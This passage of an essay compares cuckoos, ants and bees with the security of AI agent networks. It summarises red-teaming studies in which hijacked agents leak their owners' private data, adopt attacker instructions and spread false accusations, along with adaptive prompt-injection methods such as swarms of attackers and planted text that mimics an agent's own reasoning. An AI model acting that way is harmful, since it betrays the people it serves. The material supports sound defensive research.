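A signature shows that someone used a particular key, but that person may have stolen it. NIST's August post warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. It recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, which limit what a thief can do and for how long.

An attacker who takes over a genuine agent by prompt injection does not need to steal its key, because the agent signs the attacker's messages itself. Enterprise Security Tech reports on security guidance warning that a hijacked agent could approve payments or change contracts while its actions look legitimate in the logs. Signatures help investigators trace those actions, but preventing them depends on other controls. SpruceID, an identity company, argues that strict limits on what an agent may do can contain the damage even when an injection succeeds.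 With such limits, Maria's agent, for example, could waste at most $400.

An agent may also behave well until people trust it and then turn hostile after an update. Budzyn and colleagues suggest approving one exact version of an agent, identified by its hash, and examining each new version before allowing it. But an outside agent's operator may not let others inspect its software, and a prompt injection can manipulate even an approved version.

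Finally, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card may still exaggerate the agent's skills or contain text meant to manipulate its reader. The screening described earlier looks for such content. In *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools, an operator rather than the publisher writes and signs the descriptions, and may use the publisher's text only as a hint. This should make exaggerated claims less effective, but only if the operator is competent and honest. Finding out whether a description is true can take far longer than checking its signature, which takes less than a millisecond.

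### Privacy and small operators

If the law or the major platforms required every agent to identify itself, users could lose privacy. A person might send one agent to ask about an illness, compare loans and complain to a landlord. If the agent signed every request with the same key, the recipients could combine their records and learn that the requests came from the same source. If the key were tied to a legal name, they would also know whose agent it was. Some companies want legal identity to play a larger role. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, stresses verified human identity in its comments on agent security.

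One reply is that a service rarely needs to know who the person is. Loosemore argues that organizations should be able to check what a person has allowed an agent to do without learning more about the person than necessary. Budzyn and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that a purchase is within its owner's budget without revealing the budget. An agent can also use a different key for each organization, so that the organizations cannot link its requests to each other, but an expelled attacker can just as easily return under a new key.

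Small operators can create a key for almost nothing, but they worry about the money and staff needed to obtain verified status, protect keys and get onto lists of approved agents. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* points out that many agents belong to no large organization. It counts more than 40 autonomous agents with lasting identities on the open network behind the social media service Bluesky. The commenter, astral100, wants NIST to include decentralized identifiers, which owners can create for themselves.

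A self-made identifier shows that the same key holder has returned, but not who the holder is. This may be enough for an agent that posts messages or recommends restaurants, but a bank would probably want to know whom it can hold responsible. Identification requirements could therefore depend on what the agent is trying to do. Loosemore also recommends safeguards that work without identification, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. NIST warns that people can get used to approving requests without reading them, so services should probably save confirmations for unusual or irreversible actions.

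## Group defences: guards, warnings, votes and reputation

Group defences rely on neighbours' warnings, votes or a shared record of past conduct, unlike defences that one individual can use, such as a bird rejecting an egg or an agent checking a signature. A group can sometimes stop an impostor that would fool any member acting alone, but an attacker can also fake the warnings and votes.

### Successive lines of defence

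Birds that host brood parasites can attack the adult parasite before it lays, throw out its egg, or abandon or kill its chick. According to *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, earlier defences bring more benefit than later ones.

One reason is that each defence leaves fewer parasites for the next. Suppose parasites would otherwise reach 20% of nests, attacks on adult parasites keep out half of them, and egg rejection stops half of the rest. Only 5% of nests then contain a parasitic chick. By the rule for acceptance thresholds, a parent should require evidence almost five times as strong to reject a chick as she would at 20%. Good early defences can therefore leave later ones with little benefit.

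This calculation assumes that a parasite which gets past one defence is no better than others at passing the next. That assumption often fails in software. A thief with a stolen key can pass both a signature check and a check against a list of approved agents, so the second check adds no protection in that case.

*Defences against brood parasites from a social immunity perspective* (Cotter, Pincheira-Donoso and Thorogood, 2019) compares these defences with the way social insects protect each other from disease. Termite workers, for example, produce antifungal secretions that protect the brood. In both cases one animal makes the effort and others, usually relatives, benefit, but their interests can conflict. A bird that deserts a parasitized nest may raise more young in the long run, but she abandons any of her own chicks still in it. A group of agents faces a similar conflict when it suspends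 a member that may be innocent, particularly if the members have different owners.

### Learning from neighbours whom to attack

Reed warblers mob cuckoos, attacking them noisily near the nest, which makes a cuckoo less likely to lay there. Thorogood and Davies found that as cuckoos became rarer at Wicken Fen, the share of pairs that mobbed a stuffed or model cuckoo fell from 90% to 38%.

Warblers learn to mob cuckoos partly by watching their neighbours. In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen let warblers watch neighbours mob a cuckoo. The watchers then mobbed cuckoos more at their own nests, but their mobbing of parrots, which are harmless, did not increase. Watching neighbours mob a parrot did not change their response to either bird. Warblers evidently don't copy every attack they see, which should make it hard to turn them against a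 harmless target.

The warblers' learning is also specific to the cuckoo's colour. Female cuckoos are either grey or reddish brown, and the grey ones look somewhat like sparrowhawks. In a later experiment, Thorogood and Davies placed models of one colour or the other at neighbouring nests. The University of Cambridge announced in August 2012 that warblers had become more aggressive only towards the colour their neighbours had mobbed. A cuckoo of the rarer colour can therefore approach nests whose owners are alert to the common one.

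This can work even if the rare colour doesn't resemble anything dangerous. In *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, Trnka and Grim (2013) presented stuffed cuckoos, hawks and doves to great reed warblers, an aggressive host species, and found that looking like a bird of prey gave cuckoos little protection.

A shared list of false agent names has the same weakness as the warblers' learning. It warns every member about names that attackers have already used, but an attacker can choose a new one.

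### A warning that many species understand

Some birds have a special call for brood parasites. Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues analysed recordings from 26 host species (*Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, 2025). Birds of 21 species made whining calls at parasites that were similar across species and differed from their alarm calls for predators on the ground. These 21 species last shared an ancestor about 53 million years ago.

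To find out what the call refers to, the researchers put models near the nests of two Australian species for five minutes at a time. Superb fairy-wrens whined 459 times on average at a cuckoo and no more than 51 times at a snake, a bird of prey or a harmless bird. White-browed scrubwrens whined 214 times at a cuckoo and no more than 8 times at anything else. Near scrubwren nests, the model cuckoo attracted nearly ten birds of other species on average, compared with about one for the other models.

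Birds have to learn when to make the whining call, but they seem to know how to respond to it without learning. Fairy-wrens that have never met a cuckoo start whining at cuckoos only after watching experienced birds do so. Two host species in Australia and two in China responded about as strongly to whining from the other continent as to their own. However, yellow warblers in North America reacted no differently to the whining than to a harmless bird's song, so the response may not be universal.

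The call was made by 20 of 26 species in places where many parasites and hosts live together, compared with 2 of 24 elsewhere. Feeney and colleagues take this as a sign that the call helps different species cooperate. The crowds at the scrubwren nests fit that interpretation, but a comparison between species cannot show that cooperation caused the call to evolve.

The researchers' recordings were false warnings, since no cuckoo was present, and birds came anyway. When a warning works on strangers, listeners have little chance to check who sent it. The experiment used 30-second recordings, so it doesn't show how long birds would keep responding to a caller that was always wrong.

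### Policing inside a honeybee colony

Honeybees also act against members of their own colony. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs, a behaviour called worker policing. Biologists traditionally explained it by kinship, since a worker is usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that workers also do it because it makes the colony more efficient.

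Policing needs no controller because any worker can remove an egg that seems suspicious, but it fails when a parasite's egg does not. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can lay eggs that develop into females without mating, so one worker can produce a line of near-copies of herself. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of the African honeybee. There the Cape workers began to invade and kill African colonies, according to *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002).

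Invading Cape honey bee workers get past two group defences. Beekman, Wossler and colleagues found in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis)* that African guard bees treat them no differently from other bees. Once inside, the invaders quickly develop working ovaries, even if the colony has a queen, and the host workers do not kill their eggs. Cape workers also produce several of the queen's chemical signals, and *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* explains that the hosts then treat them as "false queens".

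A colony taken over by parasitic Cape workers loses its real queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year. All the parasitic workers in the affected area descend from a single worker, whose line has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. African colonies have some resistance and respond more strongly when Cape workers invade again.

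Agents that review each other's work could fail in a similar way if they skip anything that carries the mark of a trusted source.

### Agreement among ten agents

Agents sometimes have to reach a common decision, such as who gets a task or whom to expel. A Byzantine agent can prevent this by telling different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

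Three members cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose A sends an order to B and C, who then compare what they heard. B heard "attack", but C reports hearing "retreat". B cannot tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying. Because A may be honest, B must obey and attack. But if A is the traitor and did tell C to retreat, C must obey for the same reason, and the two honest members do opposite things.

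In general, without signatures, *n* members can agree despite *f* traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three traitors, but not four. In a vote, for example, the ten cannot wait for everyone, because three traitors might stay silent, so they act once a plan has seven votes. Suppose four of the seven honest agents want plan X, three want plan Y, and the traitors promise to support both. Supporters of X count seven votes and go ahead, but supporters of Y count only six and do not.

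With four traitors, the group can't wait for more than six votes. If the six honest agents split evenly between two plans, each side counts three honest votes and four false ones, so both plans pass and the group divides.

Signatures help in the three-member case because C would have to show an order signed by A. If messages always arrive on time, signatures let honest members agree on a leader's order however many traitors there are. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the limit of one third applies again, because nobody can tell whether a silent member is a traitor or an honest member whose messages are late.

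A group can also agree on something false. Suppose five agents vote on whether an agent card is genuine, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time. If all five are honest and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If two are hostile and always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest agents are, which happens 51% of the time. Honest agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting may improve accuracy only slightly even without an attacker.

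### Following the rules with false evidence

A hostile member need not contradict itself or break any rule. *Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which agents try to decide which of two answers is true. Each agent repeatedly observes something, updates its belief and averages it with its neighbours' beliefs. Hostile agents do the same, but deliberately misinterpret their observations.

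Let *uₖ* be agent *k*'s influence on the network, with all the influences adding up to 1. Let *dₖ* be the average strength of an honest agent's evidence for the true answer, and *gₖ* the average strength of a hostile agent's distorted evidence for the false one. Both are logarithms of likelihood ratios. In the long run everyone comes to believe the false answer if

Σ uₖdₖ (honest agents) < Σ uₖgₖ (hostile agents)

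Suppose there are nine honest agents and one hostile one, and each honest agent's evidence has a strength of 0.1, meaning that a typical observation is about 1.1 times as likely under the true answer as under the false one. If all ten have equal influence, the hostile agent must distort its evidence to a strength of more than 0.9, or a ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the false answer. If it has 28% of the influence and the others have 8% each, a ratio of about 1.3 is enough, so a well-connected impostor can succeed with much less conspicuous lies.

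The model assumes that nobody is looking for attackers. Its result still shows why limiting the number of hostile members is not enough, since one influential member can have as much effect as several others.

### One attacker with many identities

The one-third limit applies to identities, and one attacker may control many of them. A group of ten agents can tolerate three traitors. If it already has three and the attacker registers one more, the group has eleven members but needs thirteen to tolerate four traitors. Each further traitor adds one member but raises the required size by three, so the group still falls short. A group with 1,000 honest agents can tolerate at most 499 false identities.

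Signatures do not prevent this Sybil attack, because every false identity can have its own valid key. A single cuckoo chick can also sound like a whole brood, but its foster parents can see that it is alone in the nest. Agents that meet online have no similar physical check on how many others are really there.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur argued that a system without a trusted authority to certify identities cannot, under realistic conditions, rule out one attacker posing as many members. One test requires all members to solve a hard puzzle at the same time, within a limit that gives an ordinary computer only enough time for one. But an attacker with a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary member can still pass as a hundred members.

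Even three false identities can be enough to deceive agents that treat agreement as proof. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on a forum, exchanged private messages and traded. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it.

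Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had talked to, summaries of the conversations and the number of messages in each. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research does not report what share of agents complied, so the test demonstrates how the attack works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

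The victims tried to check the claim, but they asked witnesses the suspect had chosen. Doug and Mira made the same mistake when they asked a supposedly stolen account whether a thief had taken it over. A better check would be to ask someone the victim already knew, or to find out whether the witnesses had separate owners.

### Entry costs, vouching and reputation

A group can make false identities expensive by charging for membership. Suppose an attacker needs 500 identities to defeat a group of 1,000 honest agents and could gain $10,000 by doing so. The fee must be more than $20 to make the attack unprofitable, so the honest members together have to pay over $20,000. A refundable deposit would be less of a burden, but small operators might still struggle to pay it. Neither a fee nor a deposit would stop an attacker who cares more about damage than profit.

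A group can also admit only newcomers that a member vouches for. This uses what members already know about each other, but it fails if an impostor gets in and vouches for more. If each member may sponsor one newcomer a week, one impostor can become 1,024 in ten weeks. The group can record who sponsored whom and expel the whole branch when it finds an impostor. However, an honest agent that was tricked into sponsoring an attacker may then be expelled too, along with everyone else it sponsored.

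Reputation systems make newcomers earn trust through their work. Because an expelled attacker can return under a new name, this works only if newcomers start with little access. If a single betrayal is worth more to an attacker than the honest work required, it will behave well throughout this probation and then betray the group. An attacker with several identities can also use them to praise its own work, unless the group ignores praise from unknown members.

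An attacker may not need a reputation of its own. In another test on the Microsoft platform, researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then got a few other agents to support the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments coming from the original poster. Some agents invented supporting details, and one that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes.

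Nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. This is only one case, but it is more direct evidence about false accusations between agents than the murder game described earlier. It also shows a weakness that the reed warblers do not seem to share, since they did not attack parrots after watching their neighbours attack one.

### Robots that lose their deposits or their membership

Robot swarms provide a more controlled test of these ideas. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) builds on a system that Strobel and colleagues published in 2023. In that system, robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white tiles. They submitted their estimates to a blockchain, a shared record that each robot keeps a copy of and no robot can rewrite alone.

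Robots had to deposit tokens with each estimate. A program on the blockchain rewarded robots whose estimates were within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average, and the others lost their deposits. Robots that kept reporting false values eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

This worked for a fixed group, but Zakir and colleagues found that it could fail when robots were free to join. In their simulations, the true share was 25%. The estimate stayed correct when a healthy swarm of eight gained one crude liar every two minutes. But when half of the original robots were liars that always reported 0%, they pulled the average so low that the program rejected the honest newcomers as outliers.

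Attackers could also exploit the published 10-point limit by always reporting 9 points below the average. If a third of the robots do this and the honest ones all report 25%, a simple average settles at 20.5%. Once slightly more than half of the robots are attackers, the honest reports are more than 10 points above the average, and the program starts to reject them.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a vote. Each robot uses its own method to decide which others look suspicious and submits a list of them. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can join only when the swarm removes others, and must submit a certain number of valid estimates before voting.

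Probation worked better when newcomers had to submit ten valid estimates instead of one. The swarm removed fewer honest robots by mistake and kept its estimate closer to the truth. It also caught many more of the subtle attackers in the experiment that started with attackers already in the swarm. Subtle attackers were still harder to catch than crude liars and caused more wrongful removals.

With the vote, attackers cannot look up each robot's method and stay just within its limits. But all the honest robots in the experiments used the same method, so the experiments did not measure how much a variety of methods would help. The entry rule slows a Sybil attack but does not prevent it, because each wrongful removal opens a place that another attacker may fill. Unlike a physical robot, a new AI agent may also cost almost nothing.

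Checking work is also harder with AI agents than with the robots. The robots were all measuring the same floor, so an unusual estimate was suspicious. Agents with open-ended tasks often have no common answer to compare, so the auditor designed by Laws and colleagues has to judge the content of each agent's work.

### Warnings among AI agents

A few agents on the Microsoft platform also developed an unplanned defence by becoming cautious and posting warnings. One of them had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's most popular posts. Other agents later used similar language to refuse attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the manifesto's advice before anyone had attacked them.

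Microsoft Research concludes that these few agents limited how far attacks spread, but gives no figure for the effect. It also had no comparison group without the warnings, so some agents might have refused for other reasons, such as having seen earlier attacks themselves.

An agent that reads the manifesto's advice about private data can apply it to a request it has never seen, whereas a warbler that sees its neighbours mob a grey cuckoo learns only about grey cuckoos. However, the manifesto spread in much the same way as the false accusation, through a popular post that other agents repeated. A group that accepts advice because it is popular may therefore accept bad advice too.

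Limits on activity do not depend on anyone's judgement. In another test, a single message told each agent to send its owner's private data to the attacker and pass the instructions on. It reached all six agents in the group and circulated for more than twelve minutes. None of them stopped it, and it ended only when they reached the platform's limit on actions per agent. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how often a message can be passed on, which would have ended the chain sooner.

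## How mimics and defenders change in response to each other

When hosts reject the parasites that match them worst, the best mimics leave the most offspring, so the mimicry improves. Better mimicry then favours hosts that are harder to copy or that notice smaller differences. Biologists call this coevolution, and they call it an arms race when each side's improvements keep leading to improvements in the other. People who attack and defend AI agents also respond to each other, but they plan their changes and make them much faster.

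### Unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that the side with more to lose should evolve faster. They called this the life–dinner principle, because a rabbit that fails to escape a fox loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only its dinner. Cuckoos and their hosts have similarly unequal stakes, because a rejected cuckoo loses one egg and a deceived host may lose her whole brood.

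But most hosts never meet a cuckoo, while every cuckoo has to fool a host. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both considerations into one model. They measured the strength of selection, *S*, as the proportional gain in lifespan from doing slightly better in each encounter:

S(prey) = aN₂ / (m₁N₁ + apN₂)

S(predator) = b / (bp + m₂ap²)

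*N₁* and *N₂* are the numbers of prey and predators, and *m₁* and *m₂* are their death rates from other causes. Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, and a share *p* of them succeed. The parameter *b* measures how readily hunger kills a predator.

Suppose *a*, *m₁* and *m₂* are 1, *p* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1. If predators and prey are equally numerous, selection is twice as strong on the prey as on the predators (0.67 to 0.33). With ten prey for every predator, selection on the prey drops to 0.095, less than a third of that on the predators. This result suggests why a host of a rare cuckoo may adapt more slowly than the cuckoo even though a single mistake is so harmful, although the model does not cover brood parasites.

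### Fifty years of eggs

Few studies have followed both a mimic and its model over time. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) tracked cuckoo finches and tawny-flanked prinias in southern Zambia. They scored pattern complexity on 162 cuckoo finch eggs and 414 prinia eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, and prinias tend to reject eggs that differ from their own in complexity. Finches should therefore evolve more complex eggs, and prinias should also evolve more complex eggs to keep theirs distinct.

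The eggs of both the finches and the prinias became more complex, by an estimated 0.5% a year. A classifier that used only complexity assigned 72% of the eggs from 1970–2002 to the right species, and 70% of those from 2012–2020. Guessing would have been right half the time. The finches' eggs had therefore become no easier to mistake for prinia eggs.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that prinia eggs evolved away from finch eggs about as fast as finch eggs evolved toward them. The evidence is stronger for the finches. Their eggs gained complexity an estimated 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the prinias' eggs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 34 finch eggs came from the earlier period, so the study could also have missed a modest improvement in the mimicry.

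The study is correlational, so something else might have changed both species' eggs. The researchers considered predators and climate and found neither likely. The main predators are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and heat. The prinias' enclosed nests also hide the eggs from a distance. A warmer climate should favour fewer markings, because markings absorb heat.

### Hosts that cannot change their odour

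Some wasps are less able to evolve away from a mimic than prinias are. Cuckoo wasps of the genus *Hedychrum* enter the burrows where other wasps store paralysed prey for their young. Hosts that hunt bees and wasps coat this prey with hydrocarbons that keep mould away. The coating closely matches the host's body odour, so she can hardly change one without the other. Hosts that hunt beetles do not coat their prey, which leaves their odour free to evolve.

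In *Evidence for a chemical arms race*, Castillo, Wurdack and colleagues (2022) analysed 277 wasps from seven host and five parasite species. The odours of the hosts that hunt beetles did not overlap with those of their parasites, while the other hosts' odours did. This fits the idea that the beetle hunters' odours have evolved to differ from those of their mimics. But the average chemical distance between host and parasite was almost the same for both groups of hosts (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1).

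Individual differences may explain why the two measures disagree. Females of the same species differed more from each other in the hosts that coat their prey (0.32) than in the beetle hunters (0.17), and a more varied group overlaps more easily with another. Castillo and colleagues suggest that this variation is itself a defence, much like egg signatures.

The parasites' males provide better evidence of an arms race. Only female cuckoo wasps enter the nests, so only they benefit from smelling like the host. Among the parasites of beetle hunters, females were chemically closer to the hosts than males (0.58 to 0.68). The males' odours still resembled those of the hosts that coat their prey, which is probably the older type. Females of most of these species therefore seem to have evolved towards their hosts' new odour. The researchers did not test whether the hosts notice the remaining differences.

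### Local contests between butterflies and ants

A parasite may face strong resistance in one place and little in another. Nash, Als and colleagues studied two host ants of the butterfly *Phengaris alcon*, then called *Maculinea alcon*, in *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly* (2008). The butterfly's caterpillars exploit a colony more easily the better they match its odour.

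The two ants differ in how well they can adapt to local butterflies. Populations of *Myrmica rubra* are genetically distinct, so resistance can build up where the butterflies live. The local odours suggest a continuing arms race. Populations of *Myrmica ruginodis* mix over long distances and, according to CORDIS's *Study observes coevolutionary arms race between caterpillar and ants*, keep receiving genes from places without the parasite, which would dilute any new resistance.

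National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* reports Nash's view that *M. ruginodis* is a back-up host when *M. rubra* becomes too resistant. He also found *M. rubra* with a very different odour at a site without the butterflies, and thinks these ants won their arms race. That is plausible, but the butterflies may never have lived there.

Torres and colleagues point out that traits which help a parasite exploit one host may make it worse at exploiting others. A parasite with a back-up host may therefore match each host less closely than a specialist can, but a specialist may have trouble finding enough hosts.

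### Do ants recognize a particular enemy?

An arms race might also produce a defence against one particular parasite. In *Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?*, Delattre, Blatrix and colleagues (2012) looked for such a defence in three species of *Temnothorax* ants. The kidnapper ant *Myrmoxenus ravouxi* raids two of them. The researchers put single intruders into colonies from two French sites, only one of which had the kidnapper, and counted how often the residents bit the intruder.

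The hosts' biting showed no clear sign of a special defence against kidnappers. *T. rabaudi*, their main host, bit them about as often as it bit harmless ants of another species. The other host lives at both sites and reacted to kidnappers about equally at each.

The researchers then divided the number of bites per minute by the chemical difference between intruder and colony. On this scale, *T. rabaudi* did react more strongly to kidnappers than to the harmless species. But the kidnappers came from nests full of *T. rabaudi* workers and smelled much like them, so dividing by the small chemical difference raised their score. The result is evidence of a special response only if aggression normally rises in proportion to chemical difference.

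*T. nylanderi*, which nobody has recorded as a host, showed the clearest special response to kidnappers. At the site with kidnappers, it threw out 72% of the kidnappers that did not escape by themselves, compared with 24% of the harmless foreigners. Perhaps kidnappers avoid this species because it resists them well. But the ants may also have learned the kidnappers' odour before being collected.

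### When a defence stops paying

Dawkins and Krebs describe several ways an arms race can turn out. One side may die out, one may reach its best possible state at the other's expense, both may settle on a compromise, or the contest may cycle. A simple model shows how the burden a defence places on the defender affects the outcome.

Suppose that maintaining a defence costs a host *k*, measured in broods, whether or not a parasite comes. The defence pays only if

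parasitism rate × detection probability × loss averted > k

This condition determines whether the ability to judge eggs is worth having, while the earlier rule for rejecting a single egg applies to hosts that already have it. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and the loss averted is a whole brood, counted as 1. For a host that detects 70% of parasites, the ability is then worth having only if the parasitism rate is above about 7% (0.05/0.7). If better mimicry halves detection to 35%, the break-even rate doubles to about 14%.

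The defence can spread and decline in a cycle. If parasites target 10% of nests and hosts detect 70% of them, the defence saves an average of 0.07 broods per nest and spreads. If better mimicry then cuts detection to 35%, the defence saves only 0.035 broods per nest, fewer than it loses, and becomes less common. Parasites then find more hosts that accept them. If they reach 20% of nests, the defence again saves 0.07 broods per nest and spreads.

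If a shortage of places to live, or some other limit, keeps parasites so rare that defending against them would do hosts more harm than good, hosts may go on accepting them indefinitely. Observers could mistake this for a failure to adapt.

Hosts can also evolve tolerance, which reduces the harm a parasite does without keeping it out, and so makes rejection less worthwhile. For example, a bird that has time to nest again may lose only half of its young for the year. Rejection then averts a loss of only 0.5, so the break-even rate at 70% detection rises from 7% to 14%.

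Lasting resistance is possible if hosts change faster than parasites can follow. But once the parasites have gone, a defence that reduces the host's survival or reproduction should fade, which lets the parasites return. A defence with almost no such drawback could persist. The unusual odour of *M. rubra* at the butterfly-free site may be an example, if it protects the ants from drying out as well as any other blend.

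*Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* compares magpie-robins and shamas, two birds whose defences fit the model. Magpie-robins, which cuckoos parasitize more, rejected about half of the poorly matching artificial eggs. Shamas rejected 23% of those inside the nest cup and 13% of those just outside it. Because the comparison covers only two species, something other than cuckoos could explain the difference.

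### Parasites that punish rejection

A host may also accept a parasite's egg because rejecting it provokes an attack. Hoover and Robinson (2007) tested this with brown-headed cowbirds, which lay in the nests of prothonotary warblers, by removing cowbird eggs from some nests and leaving them in others. When cowbirds could still reach the nests, they destroyed 56% of the nests whose cowbird egg had been removed and 6% of those that still had one. No nests failed in this way when the researchers kept cowbirds out.

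A pair of warblers that rejects a cowbird egg keeps its brood 44% of the time. A pair that accepts the egg keeps the nest 94% of the time but shares it with the cowbird. By these figures, rejection is better for the warblers only if a cowbird chick would reduce their brood by more than about 53%. The calculation leaves out any later nesting attempt.

Amotz Zahavi proposed this "mafia hypothesis" in 1979. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* recounts the main objection, that retaliation takes effort and cannot bring back the parasite's lost chick. It replies that hosts may accept the next egg after an attack, which benefits the parasite's later chicks. But such flexible hosts do well only when many parasites already retaliate, so it is harder to explain how retaliation began.

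The cowbirds may have been farming the hosts rather than punishing them. In farming, a cowbird benefits from destroying a nest because the hosts start another one that it can lay in. The cowbirds also destroyed 20% of the nests that had never held a cowbird egg, and they laid in 85% of the replacements for nests they had destroyed. But farming alone does not easily explain why nests that kept the cowbird egg were so much safer, unless the cowbirds recognized their own eggs and spared them.

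*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* cites earlier models in which retaliation spreads when many hosts reject eggs, and the populations can go through cycles.

### Attackers that adapt to AI defences

Researchers often test defences against prompt injection with a fixed list of known attacks, which is rather like testing a host bird with cuckoo eggs from the last century. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, as described earlier. Most of the twelve defences failed, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

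The researchers attacked the defended system by repeatedly trying a text, watching the response, and using the most promising attempts to write new ones. One version used a genetic algorithm, which imitates mutation and selection, with a language model suggesting the mutations. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for successful attacks. Unlike a cuckoo, these attackers could find out how a defence worked before trying to defeat it.

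Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would have been 99%, so some situations were evidently much harder to exploit than others.

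Several 2026 studies tested which defences resist attacks better. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (2026)*, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. These figures come from one small model, and the gap was narrower on another.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was an ordinary program that checked answers for secrets before the user saw them, and it let none through in 15,000 attacks. But its task was narrow, and deciding whether an agent should send a particular payment is harder than spotting a known password.

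Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to an agent's actions outside the model. It cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written with Progent in mind, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker who deceives the model must still find a harmful action that the rules allow. The researchers used one weak model and one type of handwritten adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might do better.

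### Stronger attackers in November 2026

By autumn 2026, the best models resisted almost all the attacks people had devised in a public contest. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then tested models against a team of 16 attacking agents. The agents shared notes on whiteboards and could see each other's best attempts, so they too coordinated through shared traces. In each of 100 situations, they had up to 320 attempts to make the defending model take a harmless action unrelated to its task.

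Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest defender, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 situations but resisted all attempts in only 66. None of the other six models resisted in more than ten. Stronger attackers succeeded more often. Attackers that ran Gemini 4 Argon defeated it in 13% of situations within 150 attempts, while weaker models that could not see its reasoning did so in at most about 3%. One of the weaker models reached 8% when it could read the defender's reasoning.

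Attackers also benefited from experience. The strongest attackers against Gemini 3.8 Flash started without any stored strategies. The defender resisted in 5% of situations when these attackers could save what worked, and in 35% when they could not. Every attacking agent can use a strategy that one of them has found, whereas a cuckoo's successful egg pattern passes only to her descendants.

These results probably overstate the danger to a well-protected product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that sit outside the Gemini model, and models may resist harmful requests better than harmless ones. The researchers conclude that a system needs several layers of defence as well as a robust model.

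### Training attackers and defenders together

A developer can run the arms race privately before releasing a model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a varied group of defenders. In each round, the attacker may change one part of what a defender reads, such as a search result. It tries several versions and submits the best. Training then rewards the attacker for a valid success and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Rewarding task completion matters because a defender that refused all work would be safe from attacks but of no use.

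One attack that GPT-Red found closely resembles mimicry. The planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning, and the agent treats it as a conclusion it had already reached. OpenAI's research announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in the user's own message. This is a large improvement, but it measures resistance to the attacker the model trained against. A host may similarly resist its local parasite better than an unfamiliar one. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is still far from solved.

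Training only against the latest opponent could produce a cycle in which a defender learns to stop new attacks and forgets how to stop old ones. *CoER (2026)* describes a training method that avoids this by mixing earlier attackers and defenders with current ones. Hosts cannot do this because they evolve only against the parasites alive at the time.

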